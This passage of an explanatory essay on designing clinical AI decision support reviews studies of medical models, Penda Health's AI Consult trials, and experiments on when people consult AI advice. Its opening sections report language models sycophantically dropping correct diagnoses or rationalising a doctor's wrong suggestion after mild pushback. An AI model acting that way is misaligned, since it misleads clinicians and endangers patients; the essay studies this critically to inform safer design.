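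Models also changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations when the patient expressed mild doubt without naming an alternative or giving a reason. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its diagnosis in 56% of 897 cases after a user expressed only confusion, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 1%. They counted every change, including any from a wrong diagnosis to the right one.

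Other tests found much lower rates. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (Hazare, Goel and colleagues, 2026) challenged five leading models on the correct treatment for 200 invented patients, and the models gave way in 7.1% of responses. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) ran 1.2 million trials on general medical questions with five open models. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question, and gave way in 7.0% when a user raised it after they had answered correctly.

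The two studies differ on whether models defer to doctors. In the follow-up challenges, Ping and colleagues found that models gave way to 9.0% of claims from self-described physicians and 5.1% from laypeople. Hazare and colleagues found that models deferred more to users in vulnerable roles than to authorities, and most to medical students (19.3%). Because the results depend so much on the model, the task and how users push back, a hospital has to test its own tool with the kind of messages its doctors write.

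Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee independence either. It made GPT-5 less vulnerable to flawed lists in the tests by Lopez and colleagues. But *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often rationalised a wrong suggestion from a user who claimed authority. A doctor who made such a suggestion and read the model's reasoning would find a well-argued case for her mistake.

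### What agreement is worth

An AI can reasonably take the doctor's view into account. She has examined the patient, so her opinion is evidence, and a human colleague would give it some weight too. But if she treats the AI's agreement as new evidence, she is partly counting her own opinion twice.

The AI from the earlier calculation answers "pneumonia" for 85% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients with a clot. Suppose again that the doctor is 80% sure of pneumonia, and that 800 of 1,000 patients like this one have it. The table compares this AI with two AIs that were given the doctor's answer.

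| | Agrees, patient has pneumonia | Agrees, patient has a clot | Chance of pneumonia when it agrees | Clots it points out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that hasn't seen her answer | 680 | 20 | 97% | 180 |
| AI that drops half of its disagreements after seeing her answer | 740 | 110 | 87% | 90 |
| AI that always adopts her answer | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |

Agreement from the first AI should raise her confidence from 80% to 97%. Agreement from the second should raise it only to 87%, and agreement from the third shouldn't raise it at all. Yet she would see the same word, "pneumonia", from all three, and most often from the third.

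In this example, disagreement from either of the first two AIs is equally informative. When either suggests a clot, the patient has one 60% of the time, but the second AI suggests a clot half as often as the first.

People may not make this adjustment on their own. In the voice study, agreement made participants more confident even though it was scripted and carried no information. They couldn't have known that, just as a doctor using a chatbot usually can't tell how much her own message shaped its answer.

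### Separate answers can still share errors

The 97% also depends on the AI's mistakes being unrelated to the doctor's. Hiding her answer from the AI doesn't ensure that, because some patients are hard for both. In the 1,000 invented cases used to compare switching rates, the person is wrong in 300 and the AI in 250. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong in about 75 cases, but they are both wrong in 150.

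Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a tool. A hospital would record its doctors' unaided diagnoses, run the AI on the same information, and count the cases in which both are wrong. It might reject a tool if that count exceeds 1.2 times what unrelated errors would produce. The idea is sound, but few hospitals could establish the right diagnosis in enough cases, because a sample has to be very large to rule out a modest overlap. At the error rates in the paper's worked example, a doctor and an AI with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

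*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with language models on 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, it found that doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the errors of different models differed from each other. A doctor is therefore a better check on an AI than a second AI is.

Berger and colleagues estimated how much accuracy improves when a person and an AI judge a case separately. In their procedure, neither sees the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this procedure with people's unaided answers from their ten datasets and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The procedure with separate judgements was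 more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

The gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right. The second person reached the AI's answer in 71% of these cases, while people who saw the AI's advice adopted it about half as often. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person made the AI's mistake 53% of the time without having seen its answer, a sign that humans and AI share many errors. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and it accepts any error that the first person and the AI both make.

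### Withholding the doctor's answer or getting the AI's first

The most direct safeguard is to withhold the doctor's diagnosis from the AI. Telling the AI to ignore it isn't enough, since Everett et al. and Lopez et al. both gave such instructions and the models still repeated what they had been given.

Her diagnosis can also reach the AI through the patient's notes, an order for antibiotics or the wording of a question. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of models' answers to real health questions, physicians found that when a user assumed a diagnosis such as lymphoma, models discussed it without first asking about other symptoms. A doctor who asks how to treat "this pneumonia" may get the same narrow response.

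Withholding context can make an AI's opinion less accurate. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got 64.9% of radiology quiz cases right. Its accuracy rose to 70.2% when it was told that they were quiz cases, and fell to 59.9% when it was told falsely that they came from a primary care clinic. A sensible compromise is to give the AI the setting, the history and the examination findings but not the doctor's conclusion. However, the doctor's suspicions also influence which findings she collects. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may never examine the calf, and an AI that relies on her notes will then miss the swelling even if it isn't given her diagnosis. An AI that isn't given her reasoning also can't point out a flaw in it.

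The software can also get the AI's answer before the doctor enters hers, save it, and show it later. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list first for models whose answers shift easily towards the doctor's. Whether the doctor should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is a separate question about her own judgement. Once she has answered, the software can show the AI her answer so that it can compare the two views and criticise her reasoning.

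This option uses computing time on cases where nobody reads the result, and the saved answer can go out of date. If the doctor later finds the swollen calf, the software should rerun the analysis with that finding but still without her diagnosis. Saving the answer also doesn't protect the discussion that follows. Ping and colleagues found that the model gave in more to a false claim made after it had answered than to one included with the question, so a discussion with the doctor could easily lead the AI to abandon a correct diagnosis. The original answer should stay on the screen, unedited, next to anything the AI writes after seeing the doctor's diagnosis.

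### Asking for the strongest alternative

Sometimes the AI has to see the doctor's answer, for example when she wants a critique of her plan. Lopez and colleagues found that adding a simple statement that the clinician wasn't confident in her reasoning partly helped. In the three models they tested, this largely recovered the correct diagnoses that the models missed when given a flawed list, and it kept the benefit of a good list. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps. Running the AI 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in most runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% on average, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps and required much more computation.

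The doctor can also tell the AI her diagnosis and ask for the strongest case for a different one. In the invented case, this should bring up the calf and the recent surgery even if the AI agrees that pneumonia is more likely. If she withholds her diagnosis, the AI may independently reach the same wrong one and argue only for it. Asking for the opposing case also lets the AI use everything she knows.

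Its weakness is that the AI will produce an alternative even when there is no good one. In the 1,000 invented cases, the doctor's first judgement is right in 700, so in those she would be reading an argument for a wrong answer. She also can't assume the AI has found something new when it changes its own diagnosis, because the models in the study by Manoranjan and colleagues often changed their leading diagnosis in response to doubt expressed without a reason. If she saved the AI's answer before asking for an alternative, she could check whether it had already favoured that alternative.

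## Choosing between advice on request and advice that appears unasked

Asking an AI for the strongest alternative takes effort, and a doctor who feels sure of pneumonia may not bother. The tool's designers have to decide whether it shows advice only on request or also unasked. The table shows how four arrangements would work in the invented case, where the doctor suspects pneumonia and the AI suggests a clot.

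| Arrangement | What the doctor sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Button: the AI answers only when she presses it | Nothing, unless she asks | She doesn't ask when she is confident and wrong |
| Folded explanation: the answer is visible and a click opens the reasons | "Possible pulmonary embolism", but not the swollen calf | She accepts or dismisses the answer without its reasons |
| Silent check: the AI reviews every case and shows an alert only if it finds a problem | An alert when she enters "pneumonia" | No alert appears when the AI makes the same mistake |
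| Always on screen | The answer and all its reasons | She gets used to the display and stops reading it |

With a button or a folded explanation, the doctor picks the cases that get a closer look. But if she has overlooked the calf, she doesn't know that there is anything to ask about. A silent check takes that choice away from her and depends instead on the AI finding the problem. (A button can also make people think before they look, which is how Buçinca and colleagues used one in an experiment.)

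### Why people ask and why they don't

In 2020, Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein proposed that people decide what they want to know by estimating whether the information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. A positive estimate leads people to seek the information, a negative one leads them to avoid it, and an estimate of zero leaves them indifferent. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies this framework to explanations from AI.

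A doctor who is sure a patient has pneumonia expects the AI's reasons to change nothing, so she sees no use in reading them. She may also not want to learn that she missed something, and she may think she already knows what the AI will show. She makes all three judgments before reading the reasons, and they can be badly wrong. Beretta and Rinzivillo point out that people underestimate how much new information would change their understanding. People who trust a tool also see little point in checking it because they believe it is usually right.

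People can also ask for too much. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe a user who keeps asking why an AI forecasts a bad outcome that the user has no power to change. They also argue against showing everything, because a user who has to process an explanation at every step may never finish the task.

Their paper reports no experiment, and the framework is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. If a doctor opens an explanation, one can infer from the framework that she expected it to be useful, pleasant or enlightening. Testing the framework requires changing one motive and measuring whether demand for explanations changes.

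### Wanting the prediction but not the reasons

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) came close to such a test. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI rated one borrower in each pair low risk and the other high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the prediction and whether to see an explanation, which might reveal that race or gender had contributed to the rating. *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 participants.

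About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the research by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid. The repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*.

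Usefulness alone can't account for this, because a repayment bonus should make any information about repayment more valuable. Participants' feelings fit the result better, since someone who wants the bonus has a reason not to learn that earning it means penalising a borrower for her race. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared, so participants weren't avoiding explanations in general. When participants saw an explanation showing that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal allocation.

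The higher stakes in the experiment were an extra fifty cents that participants could earn by ignoring a question of fairness, though the result is often summarized as showing that higher stakes reduce the demand for explanations. In medicine, higher stakes usually mean more danger to the patient, which gives the doctor a reason to read the explanation. The experiment is closer to the situation of a doctor who would find the AI's reasons inconvenient, perhaps because she has already given the patient a diagnosis.

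A second experiment tested whether people would pay more for an explanation when it was more useful. An AI had rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had grounds to disregard the rating if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when a short tutorial explained this reasoning.

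This result may matter more for clinicians than the first one. Suppose the doctor knows that the woman's calf has been swollen for years because of an old injury. The doctor could learn from the AI's reasons whether it suggested a clot because of the swelling, and so whether to discount the suggestion. But if the doctor behaves like Chan's participants, knowing about the injury will make her less interested in opening those reasons.

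### AI Consult as a button

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its medical records system. A clinician who pressed it chose the kind of feedback she wanted, and a language model reviewed her notes on the visit.

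In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 258,106 visits up to 1 October 2024. Clinicians used the button in 21.7% of them, and monthly use rose from 4% to 47%. They preferred short answers. Of 75,519 requests, 61% were for a summary of no more than a paragraph and 15% were for a comprehensive review of several paragraphs. Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

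In interviews, clinicians said they used the button for difficult or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that a tool that gives advice only on request is likely to be underused because its users are overconfident. This is plausible but unproven, because the logs can't show how often a skipped case contained an error. It is consistent with the behavior of the melanographer who consulted her AI only when unsure.

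Penda's own account, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), reports that clinicians used the button in a higher share of visits, about 60%, though this figure may describe the months after the logs end. Even at that rate, they didn't press it in about 40% of visits. The paper also reports that in an audit of 100 cases, Penda's quality team rated 85 of the answers 4 or 5 out of 5, but that clinicians often failed to act on correct feedback that they had requested.

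### AI Consult as a silent check

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that ran in the background. Each time a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sent the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed one of three colours. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant moderate concerns, which clinicians could choose whether to open. Red meant a safety-critical problem and produced a pop-up that clinicians had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could leave their decision unchanged.

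Small choices about timing and display greatly affected whether clinicians could use the advice. Penda first ran the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Red alerts about missing details of the patient's history appeared so often that Penda loosened the threshold. Responses also slowed during the rollout, and engineers had to cut the average wait to under three seconds.

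Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who didn't, after Penda randomly divided the clinicians within each of 15 clinics. The comparison covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, between 30 January and 18 April 2025. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

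Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", those in which the last check on at least one part of the visit was still red. At first, the share was 35–40% both with and without the tool, so the pop-ups were having almost no effect. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and began coaching clinicians in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and gave weekly feedback. Managers praised clinicians who used it well, and each clinician learned how their rate compared with their peers'. By the end, the share was 20% among clinicians with the tool and 40% among those without it. The clinicians with the highest rates began leaving more visits in red again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged.

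Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which at least one part was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and stayed at 45–50% in the other group.

The left-in-red rate measures whether the record met the AI's criteria, which is a form of agreement with the AI. A clinician could turn red to green by changing the treatment, but sometimes also by typing a fuller note. Korom and colleagues next ran a better test, in which 108 outside physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

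| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month, before coaching | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the main period, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. In the first month, neither type of error fell by a statistically significant amount. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of the improvement, but Penda was also fixing slow responses during the first month, and red alerts weren't reliably visible at the start of that month. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods' results also overlap, so the study can't establish how much the coaching added.

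An infant's death shows how serious the risk can be when alerts don't display reliably. Early in the rollout, a clinician with AI Consult saw the baby, who had vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements.

The error reductions warrant some caution. The physicians judged written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a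 visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff took part in the analysis.

### A later trial without incentives

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a randomised trial of an almost identical tool at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to promote use, so the conditions were closer to those in an ordinary clinic.

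Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers of 2,000 records did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool, as Korom and colleagues had.

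The trial also showed that a compulsory alert can put advice in front of clinicians without ensuring that they follow it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decisions justified in only 284 cases. Since clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts and ignored only 232, many of the unjustified decisions must have involved following only part of the advice.

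Pushing clinicians to follow AI advice is also risky because some of the advice is harmful. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where AI gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians adopted them at least partly in 59% of those encounters, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Coaching that rewards clinicians for clearing red alerts could lead them to follow more harmful advice as well as more good advice.

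Both Penda studies used GPT-4o; Michigan Public (2026) confirms this for the randomised trial. Penda chose it partly because models that reasoned at length answered too late to be useful. GPT-4o is now several generations old. A current model would probably miss fewer problems and raise fewer false alarms, but it wouldn't by itself make clinicians act on an alert they have acknowledged.

### Hiding explanations until the person and the AI disagree

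A designer could combine a silent check with a folded explanation. The tool would compare its answer with the doctor's, keep its reasons folded when they agree and open them when they differ. People read less when the AI agrees with them, so the reasons would appear where they are most likely to get attention. In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier, the doctor and the AI agree in 750. If an explanation takes 20 seconds to read, keeping it folded in those cases saves up to four hours and ten minutes. Doctors also get used to a display less easily when it appears in a quarter of cases rather than all of them.

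The arrangement doesn't protect people from persuasive explanations of wrong answers. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that explanations improve decisions when the algorithm is right and worsen them when it is wrong. In all 100 hypothetical cases where only the doctor is right, the tool would show its misleading reasons.

The larger weakness is that shared errors go unexamined. Penda's data give some idea of how many there may be. Korom and colleagues compared the colour of the last check with the outside physicians' ratings:

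| Colour of the last check | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors were much more common after red than after green, so the colours were informative. But the outside physicians found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits where the AI identified no concerns about the diagnosis, and a treatment error in a third of those where it identified none about the treatment. Some of these may be matters of opinion, since the physicians often disagreed with each other. The table combines clinicians who saw the green tick with those for whom the software hid it, so it can't show whether the tick made anyone less careful.

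AI Consult's design may add to the problem. GPT-4o, which shifted easily in the tests by Lopez and colleagues, read the clinician's notes, including her diagnosis, before it chose a colour. A green tick may therefore partly reflect her opinion.

A tool could also open its explanation for reasons other than disagreement, such as when nobody has ruled out a dangerous alternative or when the AI's confidence is low. A hospital could also have the tool open the explanation in a random tenth of the cases where doctor and AI agree. In the invented example, that would be 75 cases, about 15 of them with a shared error. Opening the explanation would catch few of these errors directly, and only if it included evidence against the shared answer, but the hospital could follow up the cases to learn how often both are wrong when they agree.

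### A peer's opinion, always shown or only on request

Another way to check an AI's advice is to get another opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested when to show one. Online participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's judgement on every review.

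The extra opinion made people less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the peers usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. Because the AI was wrong on only five reviews and right on 15, a participant would on average avoid 0.6 errors and make 0.9 new ones. At those rates, the extra opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy didn't change significantly in this experiment. In a second one, with 516 participants, accuracy fell significantly in two of the four versions that showed an extra opinion. Whether the opinion was labeled as coming from a person or another AI made little difference.

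Lu and colleagues then put the peer's opinion behind a button, hoping people would press it mainly when the AI was wrong. Just over a third of those who had the button ever used it. Those who did were only slightly more likely to press it when the AI was wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant. With peers who usually agreed with the AI, they pressed it in 51% of reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% where it was right. With peers who usually didn't agree, the figures were 43% and 37%. Under-reliance on the AI still rose across everyone who had the button.

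Lu and colleagues found an encouraging result among 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and whose peers usually agreed with the AI. They followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for matched participants who had no button to request a second opinion, without a significant rise in under-reliance. But people who choose to ask may be more careful to begin with, and matching on age, education and similar traits can't fully remove that difference.

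The participants also worked very fast. The median time to finish the third experiment was 186 seconds. Reading all 20 reviews in that time, at 280 to 300 words each, would require about 30 words a second, several times faster than people read. Most participants must have skimmed, so the experiments show how people use a bare extra opinion as a shortcut. They are weak evidence about how a clinician who has studied a case decides whether to ask a colleague.

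### Whether liability gives doctors a reason not to look

A doctor may also avoid an AI's opinion because it could be used against her in court. The Axios news article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the problem (72.9% in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case) than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer ruled against the radiologist when they saw data on how often the AI made mistakes.

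How this affects whether doctors read the AI's explanations depends on the arrangement. If the AI answers only when the doctor presses a button, she can avoid a recorded disagreement by never pressing it. Under the other three arrangements, the disagreement may be recorded whatever she does, and leaving the explanation unread doesn't help her. A log showing that she dismissed "possible pulmonary embolism" without opening the explanation could look worse than one showing that she read it and wrote down why she disagreed. The researchers also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing a malpractice case.

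Not asking for the AI's advice could also count against a doctor. In Chan's loan experiment, other people could penalise participants who had accepted a biased recommendation to earn a bonus. According to Altiorem, the penalties were 51% higher for participants who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the rating. Jurors might take a similar view of a doctor who could have requested advice but didn't. The radiology scenarios don't test this, because the AI had given an answer in all of them.

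Doctors may have a stronger incentive to look at the AI's advice and then follow it. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the jury research, worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. A CT scan is sensible anyway for the woman in the invented case, but if the AI raises a false alarm about a patient with an obvious cold, the scan brings cost, radiation and worry.

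Proposed legal changes could strengthen that incentive. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended, as Bettelheim reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). Such a law would help a doctor who follows bad advice more than one who wrongly overrules the AI, so following the AI would become the safer choice even when the doctor has good reason to disagree. Hospitals could partly offset this by storing the AI's error rate and the doctor's reasons in the record next to the AI's answer.

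## Choosing what the user must do before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can decide what the doctor has to do before she sees an AI's advice, whether or not she asked for it. The table lists five options in order of effort and applies them to the invented pneumonia case.

| What the doctor does first | Bias it targets | Bias it may strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the AI's answer appears with the X-ray | Anchoring on her own answer, because she sees "clot" before she has settled on pneumonia | Automation bias, and anchoring on the AI's answer |
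| Waits: the answer appears after a delay | Automation bias | Confirmation bias, if she settles on pneumonia during the delay and then looks for support |
| Records a first judgement: she enters "pneumonia" | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Anchoring on her own answer |
| Gives reasons: she also writes why she thinks it is pneumonia | Automation bias, because she has reasons to set against the AI's | Confirmation bias, because she has just built a case for pneumonia |
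| Argues the opposite: she writes why it might not be pneumonia | Confirmation bias, and anchoring on her own answer | Automation bias, if her new doubts lead her to accept the AI's answer unchecked |

Many of these entries are predictions, because researchers have tested the first three options far more than the last two.

### Seeing the answer at once

Showing a wrong AI answer together with the case can make clinicians much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and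 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions probably improved accuracy, so these gaps overstate how much the wrong ones reduced it compared with unaided reading.

Wrong AI suggestions do some of their harm by leading readers to look less at the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Readers also fixated on those cases less often and for less time. The study was small. The researchers' conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), lists ten readers and 60 cases. But the evidence that the AI is wrong is in the image, so readers who search it less are less likely to find that evidence.

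Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, saw similar behaviour at a Danish hospital that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. An AI labels each retinal image green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it detects. When all of a patient's images were green, the ophthalmologists spent about five seconds on each instead of 15. One recalled a green label on an image with a large tumour, which the AI wasn't trained to detect.

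### The first "cognitive forcing" designs for AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. They called these designs "cognitive forcing functions", a term from research on diagnostic error for measures that interrupt quick, automatic judgement at the moment of decision, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Teaching people to interrupt their own judgement may not be enough. Bach and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which training medical students in cognitive forcing didn't reduce their diagnostic errors.

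Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people don't assess each explanation on its merits. Instead, people form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that view. The researchers showed 199 people online photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of meals. The paper compares six conditions:

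- **No AI:** participants saw only the meal.
- **Explanation:** the AI's suggestion and its reasons appeared at once.
- **Uncertainty:** the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- **On demand:** participants had to press a button to see the suggestion and reasons.
- **Update:** participants answered first, then saw the advice and could revise.
- **Wait:** the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

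The last three are the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues pooled them and compared them with the two designs that showed advice at once.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
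| Whole swap correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap correct when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

With forcing, over-reliance in picking the ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. For the whole swap it fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Forcing also didn't improve accuracy overall. The AI was right on nine of every 12 meals that counted, so the averages imply that people picked the right ingredient in about 72% of those nine with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Because the AI was usually right, this small drop nearly cancelled out the large gain on the few meals where it was wrong. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether recording an answer works better than waiting.

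Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people least liked the designs that helped them most, but the average ratings support a milder claim. On a five-point scale, participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no harder to use for the task. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted a system less did better when the AI was wrong. However, one would expect this under any design, since people who distrust an AI copy fewer of its mistakes.

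The paper also reports results by participants' "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct swaps from 2% to 11% among participants in the upper half for this trait. In the lower half, the share rose only from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. But the two halves gained almost equally on picking the ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. The dislike of forcing was also concentrated in the upper half, whose wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with forcing. The lower half rated the forcing designs about the same as the others.

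Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest, in two tasks (finding the shortest path through a network and correcting errors in text). Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, people who committed to an answer first followed wrong advice more often.

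### Experts who record an answer first

Specialists may be less willing than online volunteers to change an answer they have already recorded. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's estimates with the image. The others recorded provisional answers, pressed a button to reveal the estimates, and could then revise their answers.

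Radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answer when the AI's was different. Similarly, people in the dropout study who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. The radiologists who answered first also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. That last result is worrying because disagreeing with the AI is a good reason to ask someone else.

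Agreeing with the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong, isn't an improvement in itself. In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier, the person gets 738 right with the AI's help. If recording a first judgement halved both switching rates, she would get 719 right, because she would correct 36 fewer errors and make only 17 fewer new ones.

In the veterinary study, radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once agreed with it more often. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but they benefited only marginally because they also accepted more of its errors. For potentially life-threatening findings, it made little difference when they saw the answer.

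### A mammography study with planted errors

Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led a study in *European Radiology* that measured the harm from wrong advice in both orders. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, once alone, once with an AI, and once with an AI that added heatmaps. In 30% of cases, without the radiologists' knowledge, the researchers moved the AI's rating one category up or down on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

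| Cases with an altered AI rating | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: radiologist followed the wrong rating | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI second: radiologist gave up a correct first reading for the wrong rating | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two rows count different things, so they aren't a fair comparison of the orders. When the radiologist saw the AI's answer first, the count can include errors she would have made alone. When she saw it second, the count includes only cases in which she abandoned a right answer, so the 33.9% leaves out any case in which she had already chosen the same wrong category as the AI and kept it. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that recording an answer first protected the radiologists.

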